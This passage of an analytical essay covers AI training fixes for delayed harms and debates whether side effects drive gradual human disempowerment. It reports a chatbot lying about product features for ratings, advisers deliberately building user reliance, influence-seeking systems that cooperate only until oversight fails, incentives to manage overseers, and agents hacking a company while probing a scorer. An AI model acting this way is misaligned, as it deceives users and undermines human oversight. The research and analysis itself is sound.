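For slow effects on users, a judge can rely on what researchers have learned from studying other people. If a month-long trial showed that flattery isolates people, developers could tell raters to score flattering replies lower, even though no rater could see the harm in a single reply.

### Showing the rater what happened next

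Hindsight training shows the rater a simulated outcome instead of asking her to predict one. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried this with chatbots that advise people on purchases, restaurants and courses. In the shopping task, a simulated customer asks about three products, whose features only the chatbot can see, and decides whether to buy one. Before the rating, another language model simulates what the customer discovers after the purchase.

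The researchers also measured how well the customer really did. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product that lacks a required feature scores −1. Otherwise, the score is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so someone who pays $500 when the cheapest suitable television costs $400 scores 0.8.

When training used ratings given immediately after the conversation, satisfaction rose steadily while the true score fell below zero. In one case, a customer wanted a television with 8K resolution, and the chatbot falsely claimed that two of the three televisions had it, when none did. With hindsight ratings, both satisfaction and the true score rose, and the chatbot said that none of the televisions had the feature. Language models played the customers and raters during training, but hindsight training also improved both measures in a later study with real people.

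Even an inaccurate simulation can remove the incentive to mislead. Under ordinary ratings, a chatbot can earn a higher rating by making the customer too optimistic about the purchase. Under hindsight ratings, a model simulates the outcome without relying on the chatbot's claims about the product, so exaggeration can't make the simulated product better. Errors in the simulation may still make the advice worse, but the chatbot can't cause them by exaggerating.

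Farquhar and colleagues object that feedback based on outcomes brings back multi-step hacks, as in the loan task. The objection seems weaker for shopping, because the chatbot's reply can't change whether the television has the feature. It matters more for an agent that acts over many steps and can change the situation in which its results will appear. Hindsight training helps with a failure that MONA allows, in which a rater would immediately approve of a misleading reply. MONA helps with long strategies that a rater would approve of after seeing the outcome.

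For long-run effects, the main limit is what the simulation includes. A model can check a product's features against a list, but nobody has a reliable list of how a year of advice affects someone's judgement. If the simulation leaves out reliance on the chatbot, training won't take account of it. Simulating outcomes also adds work to every rating. According to Liang and colleagues, the training schemes they knew of for commercial advice chatbots used immediate satisfaction, and no company is publicly known to have switched to simulated hindsight.

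### Penalties for side effects

Designers can't list everything that an agent should leave alone. Around 2020, AI safety researchers worked on impact measures, which penalize an agent for changing its surroundings in general. A simple version replaces the task reward with

task reward − λ · d(actual state, baseline state)

where d measures how different two states are and λ sets the size of the penalty. The baseline is what the state would have been otherwise. A robot that breaks a vase on its way across a room would then lose reward even if nobody had thought to mention vases.

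A penalty can control a late effect even if the system has a short horizon, as long as the damage has an early sign. In the trust example, an exaggerated headline gains 0.1T immediately and reduces trust by 0.01T. If the designers can measure that small loss and set the penalty's weight λ above 10, even a system with a horizon of one reward will choose the honest headline. But they have to know that trust matters, measure it precisely and choose a suitable λ.

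The choice of baseline also causes problems. If designers compare the world with its starting state, they penalize changes that would have happened anyway, and an agent may gain by preventing them. A recommender, for example, might try to stop its readers from changing their minds. Designers can avoid this by comparing the world with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, but they must then estimate that default, as they must for path-specific objectives.

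Carroll and colleagues (2022) apply the idea to people's preferences. They train a model on records of what a recommender showed its users and what the users chose, so that it can estimate each user's preferences and how they change. They then use the model to simulate a new recommender before anyone deploys it. The model predicts a user's choice, adds it to the user's history and predicts the next one, so it can estimate where the user's preferences would end up.

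Next, they compare this path with a "safe" one, such as how the user's preferences would change if she saw random recommendations. At each step, they take how much she values the chosen item and subtract how much she would have valued it with the safe preferences. The distance between the paths is the sum of these differences. For example, if she values a post at 0.9 but would have valued it at 0.4 with the safe preferences, that step adds 0.5 to the distance. Training can then penalize large distances.

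In a simulation with artificial users, a recommender trained for long-term engagement pushed all users' preferences towards the same point. A myopic recommender did this too, but less strongly. A third recommender, penalized for shifting preferences, still attracted engagement. On the researchers' measure, which counts preference shifts against a recommender, the long-term one scored 35 per cent worse than the myopic one, which scored 40 per cent worse than the penalized one. A learned model predicted the shifts almost as well as a method given the exact workings of the artificial users.

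The measure compares only how much people value the items they choose, so in the news example it can miss a reader's loss of interest in other topics. Suppose a year of crime stories destroys a reader's interest in the town council but leaves her liking for crime stories unchanged. If the recommender shows only crime stories, every chosen item is worth the same under both sets of preferences, and the distance is zero.

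A model trained on past records may also be wrong about a recommender unlike any in those records. The method is deliberately cautious, so it penalizes harmless changes that don't resemble those it treats as safe. Carroll and colleagues tested it only on artificial users, and no platform is publicly known to use such a penalty.

Some AI systems are also meant to change people. A tutor or therapy chatbot that didn't change its users would be useless. Carroll and colleagues (2024) compare eight ways of deciding which version of a person should judge an AI system's influence. They find that each either permits influence people may not want or is too cautious to be practical. Relying on a person's judgment from before the influence can keep them from reconsidering their views. For example, a therapy chatbot that optimizes for a patient's initial opinions might encourage unhealthy patterns of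 thought, even if the patient would later have questioned them. Relying on the person's judgment afterwards rewards the system for changing their views to ones that favor its influence.

One proposal allows a policy only if every version of the person that the system could bring about would prefer it to doing nothing. If a system could convert Bob to conspiracy theories by showing them to him, his original self would reject any policy that does so, even though his converted self would welcome it. The only policy permitted in his case is therefore to do nothing.

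### Holdouts and early signs

Companies can also measure late effects directly by keeping a random group of users away from a system, or from changes to it, for a year or more. Facebook's long-running holdout for adverts is an example. A chatbot company could keep 1 per cent of its users on last year's version and survey both groups about their beliefs, skills and reliance. If 5,000 people in each group answered, a difference of 0.04 standard deviations would be two standard errors from zero.

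Unlike a longer horizon, such a survey can cover effects that no reward measures, as long as someone thinks to ask about them. It also measures the combined effect of all updates, which is useful when the developers can't tell which of a hundred updates caused a problem. But it misses changes that reach both groups through friends, news and the rest of society.

A long holdout is a modest burden for the company but may be a serious one for the people in it, who go without improvements, including safety fixes. If a company replaces its model every few months, the results of a two-year holdout will also mostly apply to models it no longer offers. Some large platforms run long holdouts, but no chatbot developer is publicly known to run one that tracks users' beliefs or skills for years.

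To get answers sooner, companies look for short-term measures that predict late outcomes. Google, for example, forecast ad blindness from the quality of adverts. Its revised advert auction shows that a deployed system can account for a late effect without waiting to observe it each time.

A short-term measure reliably predicts a long-run outcome only while the two stay connected for the same reasons. Suppose that in past tests, every extra point of satisfaction after two weeks came with half a point of well-being after a year. A new version of a chatbot gains one point of satisfaction through flattery, so the forecast is a gain of 0.5 points of well-being. But its bad advice lowers users' well-being by 0.8 points, which leaves a net loss of 0.3. If the company tests thousands of versions and keeps those with the highest satisfaction, it will tend to select versions like this one. Long holdouts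 are still needed to check whether the forecasts hold.

### Liability and charges

A company may measure a harm and still have no reason to reduce it. Google acted on ad blindness because the lost clicks cost it money. When the harm falls on other people, economists often recommend a charge equal to the damage, so that whoever causes it pays for it. In the trust example, a charge of more than 10 per unit of lost trust would make the honest headline more profitable.

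A charge for harm works through the outer loop. It makes b, the payoff from a late effect in that loop, negative when the effect is harmful, so a company that compares versions by profit will tend to choose less harmful ones, even if its engineers don't know how to write the harm into a training reward. But if every version does the same amount of harm, the company has no less harmful version to choose, and the charge only raises the price until someone develops an alternative.

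Liability has a similar effect, except that the company pays after a court has found it responsible. It works much better for specific injuries, such as those of a person who followed dangerous advice, than for slow, widespread effects. Suppose 1,000 of a chatbot's million users would have developed a serious problem anyway, and the chatbot raises the number to 1,100. The chance that the chatbot caused the problem for any one of the 1,100 is about 9 per cent. If a court requires each person to show that the chatbot more likely than not caused their problem, all 1,100 will lose, including the 100 it harmed.

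A charge based on the total could cover those 100 cases, but a regulator would need to know how many people would have had the problem anyway. A holdout could provide that number. But a company that pays only for harm it has measured has a good reason not to measure any, so the regulator would have to require holdouts or give outside researchers access to the data.

Charges can also make AI systems less useful, since companies may withdraw useful features if the regulator sets a charge too high. If the regulator charges only for harms that are easy to count, companies may shift the damage to harms that are harder to count. No government is publicly known to charge AI companies for slow changes in their users' beliefs or skills. Lost skills may be easier to charge for, since most people agree that a doctor should be able to find polyps when the software fails. A government that charged for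 changes in political beliefs would have to decide which beliefs count as damage.

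## Are unsteered effects a central mechanism of gradual loss of control or a minor one?

In most accounts of gradual loss of control, people lose influence through many ordinary decisions, and no AI system seizes power. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) calls such a loss permanent if people can no longer shape important decisions in practice and have no realistic way to regain that ability. Both conditions could hold while people stay numerous and prosperous and keep their votes and official titles.

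Unsteered effects are central to gradual loss of control if it would not happen without them, or would be much smaller. We can test this by imagining AI systems that do the same work just as well and as cheaply, but without the side effects that training ignores. If people would lose their influence anyway, the side effects are minor, however common they are. Two causes can both be central, as when a flood happens only if the river is high and the dyke is neglected, so that dealing with either would prevent it.

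### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well because people deliberately influence them, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these systems can't run without people. In the United States, about 60 per cent of economic output goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. Governments need taxpayers and officials, and even a dictator needs police officers, who may refuse an order.

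If AI replaces people in these roles, the dependence weakens. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states that live on oil revenue, which tend to respond less to their citizens because they don't need to tax them. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI companies would likewise have less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. People might stay rich for a while through investments or state benefits as their influence shrank. In the worst case, AI systems would outbid people for land and energy, leaving them struggling to meet basic needs.

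Attempts to fix one system can put more strain on another. A government could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income, which would protect living standards. But citizens would then rely for their income on a state that no longer needed their taxes.

According to Kulveit and colleagues, gradual loss of control can happen even while every AI system follows the goals it was given. The main cause they name is that machines will become more competitive than people at almost everything, which can weaken human control without any unsteered effects. If a tax office replaces 500 clerks with software that assesses every return correctly, the clerks can no longer refuse an unlawful order. This check disappears even if the software doesn't change anyone's beliefs or skills, and it would also disappear if engineers had written the software by hand instead of training it.

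Part of the process doesn't require an AI system to act. Companies and students may stop paying for training in work they expect machines to take over, so human skills decline before the machines arrive.

The same applies to culture. Kulveit and colleagues point out that ideas have always needed human hosts, so ideas that badly harmed their communities tended to disappear with them. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) calls this a strength of the argument. Cultures have had to keep people productive to last, and that constraint disappears once AI does the work. Here, replacing people with AI removes a restoring force, whatever side effects the AI systems have.

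Competition drives the replacement, much as in Critch's story, but it rewards companies for cutting costs, not for weakening citizens' influence over their government. The loss of political influence is a by-product of competition, just as the loss of trust is a by-product of training that leads to exaggerated headlines. It becomes a steered effect when somebody profits from it. AI companies, for example, already have a financial reason to oppose some regulation.

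The steps in the account therefore have different drivers:

| Step | What drives it | Does anything select for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Companies and states replace people with AI | Lower costs and faster decisions | Yes, competition |
| Citizens lose influence over governments | Governments need fewer workers, soldiers and taxpayers | Not at first |
| AI-made content exploits psychological weaknesses | The search for whatever holds attention | Yes, training and A/B tests |
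| AI systems pursue rewards that already harm people | Better optimization of existing incentives | Yes, training and competition |
| Odd habits spread from one model to another | AI-written text in training data | No |

Kulveit and colleagues give an example of the last step. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes took on a moody, defensive character that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Even a model from another company, Llama 3.1 405B, behaved similarly after a few lines of prompting, though presumably nobody had trained it to do so. The episode shows an unsteered effect spreading, but the harm was small, and companies now usually adjust their models to prevent the behaviour, which is a restoring force.

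*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) classifies gradual loss of control as an unintentional result of interactions among many parties. In its example, the event that leads to harm is again the replacement of workers.

The term "unsteered effects" is more informative if it covers only what AI systems do to people and institutions beyond doing the job well. On this definition, Kulveit and colleagues' argument would hold almost unchanged even if there were no unsteered effects. One could also count replacement as an unsteered effect, since the software's good work leads the office to dismiss its clerks. Unsteered effects would then be central almost automatically, but so would the side effects of every useful machine since the power loom.

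Side effects may matter more before AI systems have fully replaced people. Sharma and colleagues, who studied conversations with Claude, expect people to compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI systems working alone. Suppose lawyers who use an assistant gradually adopt its judgement about which settlements are fair, and their firms handle twice as many cases. Competition would then spread those judgements through the profession, even though every lawyer still had a job and signed every document.

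### Small harms and a final shock

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) proposes that an existential catastrophe could build up from smaller disruptions as well as come from a single decisive event, which is how the philosopher Toby Ord treats it. The disruptions would weaken economies, democratic institutions and social trust until a modest shock caused a collapse that nobody could reverse.

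In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) summarizes the harms in her main scenario as manipulation by AI assistants, threats to digital and biological security, surveillance and loss of trust, economic disruption, and violations of rights. Most of these could happen without unsteered effects. Attackers and governments choose to carry out cyberattacks and surveillance, and much of the economic disruption comes from replacing workers. Training may reward an assistant for manipulating its users. The loss of trust is the clearest example of an unsteered effect, because it can follow from all the other harms without anyone wanting it.

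The separate harms in the scenario could still be steered even though nobody aims at the collapse. Similarly, two farmers who each deliberately divert a stream can dry up a lake that neither had thought about.

Whether unsteered effects are central also depends on how much damage a society can repair, not just on their share of the damage. Suppose a society starts with 100 points of resilience and becomes liable to collapse below 40. Steered and deliberate harms remove 5 points a year, and unsteered effects remove 1. Without repairs, the society falls to 40 in 10 years, and removing the unsteered effects would only delay this to 12. But if courts, voters and engineers repair 5 points a year, it falls to 40 in 60 years with the unsteered effects and never does without them. The same small effect is therefore minor when nothing is repaired and central when repairs offset the other harms. Kasirzadeh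 doesn't estimate how close real institutions are to offsetting those harms, and such an estimate would be hard to produce.

### Optimizing what people can measure

The first of two parts in Paul Christiano's essay *What failure looks like* (2019) is about goals that people can easily measure over short periods. A campaign can quickly test which messages persuade a voter to support a candidate, but it can't easily test whether electing the candidate helped create the society the voter wanted. Machine learning widens the gap between how well people can pursue easily measured goals and how well they can pursue others, because it can try a huge number of strategies for raising whatever people measure.

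Christiano expects the measures to diverge from what people care about. A police force might lower the number of complaints by hiding its failures and intimidating the people who complain. Advisers might convince investors that they are doing good with their profits without actually helping them do so. For a while, people can correct such problems by improving the measures. But the corrections eventually become too complicated for human reasoning, so people use trial and error to find those too.

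These effects are steered, even with a short horizon, because hiding a failure reduces complaints today. The same short-term feedback also leaves late effects unsteered, but the damage in the first part of the story comes from what the feedback rewards.

The second part is about systems that perform well in training to gain influence, a possibility Carlsmith later studied. Such systems would behave helpfully as long as people could recover from the systems' failure. During a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, recovery might become impossible, and the systems would then have no reason to keep cooperating.

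*What Failure Looks Like: Distilling the Discussion* (2020) distinguishes the two parts of *What Failure Looks Like* by what the AI systems are trying to do. In the first part they try to do their jobs very well, and in the second they take hostile action. One reader adds in a comment that the systems in the first part need not be narrow tools without aims of their own. Training or learned goals would steer most of the harm in both parts.

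Unsteered effects have a supporting role in the second part. Influence-seeking systems can succeed only if society can no longer manage without automation, and that dependence may grow simply because the systems are useful. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano imagined people delegating their work to 100 billion AI "employees". People would then have no alternative workforce, and the system would be powerful enough to stop anyone from reversing the change.

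Two papers from 2026 differ on how much steering gradual loss of control requires. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats people's ability to override an AI system as a disadvantage to that system under any goal, even the goal of serving human welfare. The system would then benefit from managing the people who can override it, which is an instrumental control incentive. Training can create that incentive only if the override falls within the training horizon. For example, a chatbot scored one reply at a time gains no reward by preventing its developers from retraining it next month.

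*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) calls policy myopia the primary mechanism of disempowerment, but it means short-sighted public policy by governments, not AI systems trained on short horizons. It argues that amplified outrage makes public debate look inefficient, so governments delegate more decisions to AI. People then lose the ability to make those decisions, so they can't contest the results, and the loss becomes irreversible. A feed that amplifies outrage to gain clicks is steered, and governments choose to delegate. Only the loss of ability clearly fits the definition of an unsteered effect. The argument also needs all five links to hold. If each had an 80 per cent chance of holding, independently of the others, the whole chain would have a 33 per cent chance.

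### How reliance on an adviser can grow

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, offers a mathematical model of an AI system that can only give advice. The variable ε is the fraction of a person's behaviour that follows the advice. After each message,

next ε = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

where η is how strongly the message builds reliance and δ is how quickly reliance fades. The adviser's reward is the person's approval, and people who rely on the adviser approve of its answers more readily.

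In each round, the adviser can give its most helpful answer or a slightly less useful one that builds reliance. In Oberman's numerical example, building reliance lowers approval by 0.1 immediately. If the person starts with no reliance, it then raises approval by 0.01 in every later round. With a discount factor of 0.95, doing this in the first of 15 rounds adds a total of 0.097 to later approval, which is less than the 0.1 lost. With 16 rounds, it adds 0.102, which is more than the loss. If reliance never fades and sessions never end, the best strategy is to build reliance for 64 rounds, until about 47 per cent of the person's behaviour follows the advice, and then stop.

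The result supports the view that steering matters most. The same adviser with the same reward is harmless in short sessions and builds dependence in long ones, so ending the session early enough removes the incentive to build dependence. Oberman also considers a fixed cap on the adviser's influence, which limits how much control the person can lose from then on. Neither safeguard reverses the effects of earlier advice.

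They also don't prevent skills from declining through disuse. Oberman notes that this decline can happen even if the adviser has no incentive to cause it, and leaves it out of the calculation. If the decline is large, the model omits the most important loss.

The model also assumes that ordinary helpful answers build no reliance, but Oberman's own illustration suggests that they do. Someone asks an assistant for driving directions, finds that they are usually right and stops checking them. A year later, she can't work out the route by herself. If each helpful answer has an η of 0.001 and δ is 0.0005, reliance settles at two thirds, which is more than the scheming adviser wanted. If δ is 0.01, it settles at 9 per cent. The adviser has no incentive to build reliance in either case, and the outcome depends on how quickly people return to their own judgement.

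Short sessions would help less in that case. In the model, a reset returns the person's reliance to a baseline, which Oberman acknowledges may be high for a trusting user. Even if a company erases a chatbot's memory between conversations, the user still remembers that it gave good directions.

### Losing control by accident

Critics of myopic training argue that an AI agent would not tamper catastrophically with its own reward by accident, because tampering is difficult. The agent would have to intend it, so they think developers should concentrate on preventing such intentions. The same reasoning would make unsteered effects a minor danger in general. If taking over a computer network requires ten particular steps, and an agent has a one-in-a-hundred chance of taking each by accident, the chance of it taking all ten is one in a hundred billion billion.

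Gradual decline doesn't require a particular sequence of steps. A programmer who stops debugging will get worse at it in almost any circumstances. In Farquhar and colleagues' terms, the machinery that computes a reward may be stable, since random actions rarely damage it, but a skill that needs practice is not. The argument from difficulty is therefore a good reason to doubt accidental takeovers, but not much of a reason to doubt gradual decline.

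A better version of the argument is that people lose control permanently only if they also lose their means of recovery. Suppose elections, courts, the press, competitors and public protest could each correct a decline, and each has a 20 per cent chance of failing. If the failures are independent, all five fail in about one case in 3,000.

But the safeguards may not fail independently. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of a common cause that raises each one's probability of failure to 90 per cent. If that probability is otherwise about 12 per cent, each safeguard still fails 20 per cent of the time overall, but all five fail together in about one case in 17. One such cause might be that judges, journalists and election officials take advice from the same few AI models, particularly since different models often make the same mistakes. Kulveit and colleagues describe another, in which companies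 use their growing wealth to influence both politics and culture.

Accidental loss of control is therefore most plausible where many safeguards depend on the same systems. That dependence may not yet be strong enough to disable those safeguards, and the probabilities used here are invented.

### Would people notice and push back?

Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that societies would not slide passively into disempowerment. In his reading, the feedback in both Kasirzadeh's and Kulveit and colleagues' scenarios only makes matters worse. He thinks the scenarios leave out how people have responded to disruptive technology. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the early 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI. Many of the workers AI threatens today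 are highly skilled, and they may be better placed to organize.

Jedlička also gives psychological and political reasons. People who feel that somebody is taking away their freedom often try to restore it. Governments also differ in their approach to AI. The European Union has strict AI laws and a tradition of protecting workers, while the Chinese state can control deployment directly, so a loss of control that spreads evenly across the world seems unlikely to him. The expectation of powerful AI might even cause what he calls a "social singularity", a political upheaval large enough to redirect or stop its development before it arrives.

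His criticism is partly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask why people wouldn't notice and coordinate. They argue that AI would weaken the opposition. Workers would lose their bargaining power from striking once machines could do their jobs, and police with AI surveillance might predict and stop protests before they begin. But they mostly explain how opposition could fail and say little about when it would succeed. Jedlička doesn't estimate how often resistance reverses a change either, and he acknowledges that the machine-breakers had only a short-lived direct effect.

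In his essay, Christiano expects many people to have a vague sense that something is wrong and to support populist reforms, but he expects the reforms to be poorly targeted because nobody can say exactly what the problem is. He also expects countries that slow down their use of AI to fall behind others economically and militarily.

The argument from pushback is also stronger against some causes than others. A dismissed worker knows what she has lost and whom to blame, but a reader may not notice that her beliefs have shifted over five years, much as scientists cut back on "delve" but not on "significant". If Jedlička is right, resistance will limit replacement more than side effects that are hard to notice. Total loss of control would then be smaller, but unsteered effects would make up a larger share of it.

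Side effects may also divide the opposition. Jedlička expects some people to become attached to AI companions and defend the companies that provide them, while others come to resent the technology. He imagines a political conflict between "AI-loyalists" and "anti-AI radicals". This could happen without companies training their chatbots to create political supporters, though they may well train them to be pleasant companions.

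Jedlička himself doubts that resistance will always be enough. Societies have often corrected their technological mistakes, but the societies that survived are not a fair sample, and none of them faced machines more intelligent than people. He also mentions fossil fuels, whose effect on the climate became clear only after economies depended on them. This is a fairly close precedent for unsteered effects, because nobody aimed to change the climate and few people resisted the change until it was hard to undo.

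### Which danger comes first?

Another reason to consider unsteered effects minor is that steered behaviour is already causing serious incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), by the AI evaluation organization METR, concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how their test's scorer worked. A system that pursues its score in unwanted ways can do more damage in a few days than a gradual change in users' habits does in a year.

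In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger thezvi regards gradual disempowerment as the default outcome even if developers learn to align AI systems with their users, but only "if nothing more dramatic goes wrong first". He thinks many other failures could come sooner and move faster.

This is a good reason for developers to deal with steered behaviour first. But it is little evidence about what would drive a gradual loss of control, because a sudden attack is a different kind of event. If developers prevented every attack, all the candidate explanations for the gradual process would remain.

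Visible incidents may also strengthen restoring forces, since they give regulators and the public a specific event to respond to. Christiano worries that if people are good at fixing small failures, they may see no medium-sized failure to warn them before a very large one. Slow side effects give even less warning, because there is no single event to investigate when thousands of officials each become slightly worse at checking the advice they receive.

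### Weakened defences and systems that exploit them

On a middle view, unsteered effects do little direct harm but weaken the defences against systems that do. If the defences undo a fixed share of the deviation at each step, a steady push produces a deviation that settles at the size of the push divided by that share, so weakening the defences multiplies the effect of the push. Suppose the point of no return is a deviation of 5, unsteered effects push by 0.01 per step, and steered behaviour adds 0.04. The combined push eventually passes that point if the share undone per step stays below 1%.

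| | 5% undone per step | 0.5% undone per step |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered push only | 0.2 | 2 |
| Unsteered and steered push | 1 | 10 |

Only a steered push combined with weakened defences passes the threshold of 5. Either strengthening the defences or removing the steered push would prevent the loss. If unsteered effects weakened the defences, they are central even though their own push is small.

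For example, officials at a transport ministry might spend ten years using an AI assistant to draft safety rules. They still read and sign every rule, but they gradually lose the ability to write one themselves. A manufacturer then proposes a rule with a hidden loophole, drafted by another AI system that was trained to obtain favourable regulation. The officials ask their assistant about the rule, and it misses the loophole. Officials who still wrote their own rules might have found it. Training steered the manufacturer's system towards the loophole, but nobody trained the assistant to make the officials less capable.

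Christiano's influence-seeking systems depend on a similar opportunity. They cooperate until society can no longer recover from their failure, and much of society's dependence on them could have developed because they were actually useful.

Some evidence supports each half of this view. Trials have found that people can learn less when an assistant does the work, and that some models act on their beliefs about what a grader rewards. But the trial of experienced doctors in Norway found no clear loss of skill, so reliance doesn't always weaken a defence. None of these studies shows a steered system succeeding because people had lost skills.

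Causes other than unsteered effects could also weaken the defences. If the ministry had dismissed its rule-writers to save money, replacement would have caused the weakness. If the assistant's developers had rewarded it for being indispensable, the weakness would have been a steered effect. In the first part of Christiano's story, systems weaken oversight directly, because hiding failures raises their scores. On the middle view, unsteered effects are central only where people keep their positions but lose the ability to use them, and no one gains from that loss when it happens.

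This seems most likely in work where people approve what AI systems produce. Employers have a reason to keep these people, since the law or the public may require a human signature, but may have little reason to check whether they could still do the work themselves. The same could happen in a court, a hospital or a company's board.

The middle view is also easy to overapply in hindsight. Almost any successful deception involves someone failing to notice it, and one can always say that an earlier generation would have been more alert. To support that claim, researchers would need to show that people who had not relied on AI caught more of the same errors.

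### What each side would expect to see

These explanations lead to different expectations. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the shares of economic output that go to human workers and to AI, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the complexity of new laws. Some of these would respond to replacement sooner than to side effects.

| Situation | If unsteered effects are central | If replacement is central | If steered behaviour is central |
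|---|---|---|---|
| Where people lose influence first | In jobs where they keep their authority but rely on AI advice | Where AI takes over jobs and provides tax revenue | Where weaker oversight raises scores or profits |
| Companies limit chatbots' memory and the length of sessions | Little change | Little change | Reliance grows more slowly |
| A country keeps people in key jobs but gives them AI advisers | Influence declines anyway | Influence mostly holds | The result depends on what training rewards |
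| People stop using AI but keep their positions | Their abilities return slowly, or not at all | They keep most of their influence | The pressure stops, unless other AI systems maintain it |

The middle view predicts that errors and biased advice will do more damage in offices that have relied on AI for years than in offices that have just started using it, even when both use the same systems and face the same attempts at manipulation.

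Several likely developments would fit more than one explanation. Laws might become longer and harder to understand because AI systems drafted them for other AI systems to read, because lobbyists' systems had learned to hide favours in them, or because nobody was trying to keep them short. A fall in labour's share of economic output would be easier to interpret. Kulveit and colleagues describe that share as remarkably stable in the United States for more than a century, so a large and lasting fall as companies adopted AI would support the replacement account. If people clearly lost influence while the share stayed near 60 per cent, replacement could not be the main cause. The main cause would have to be what AI systems were doing to people who still had their jobs.
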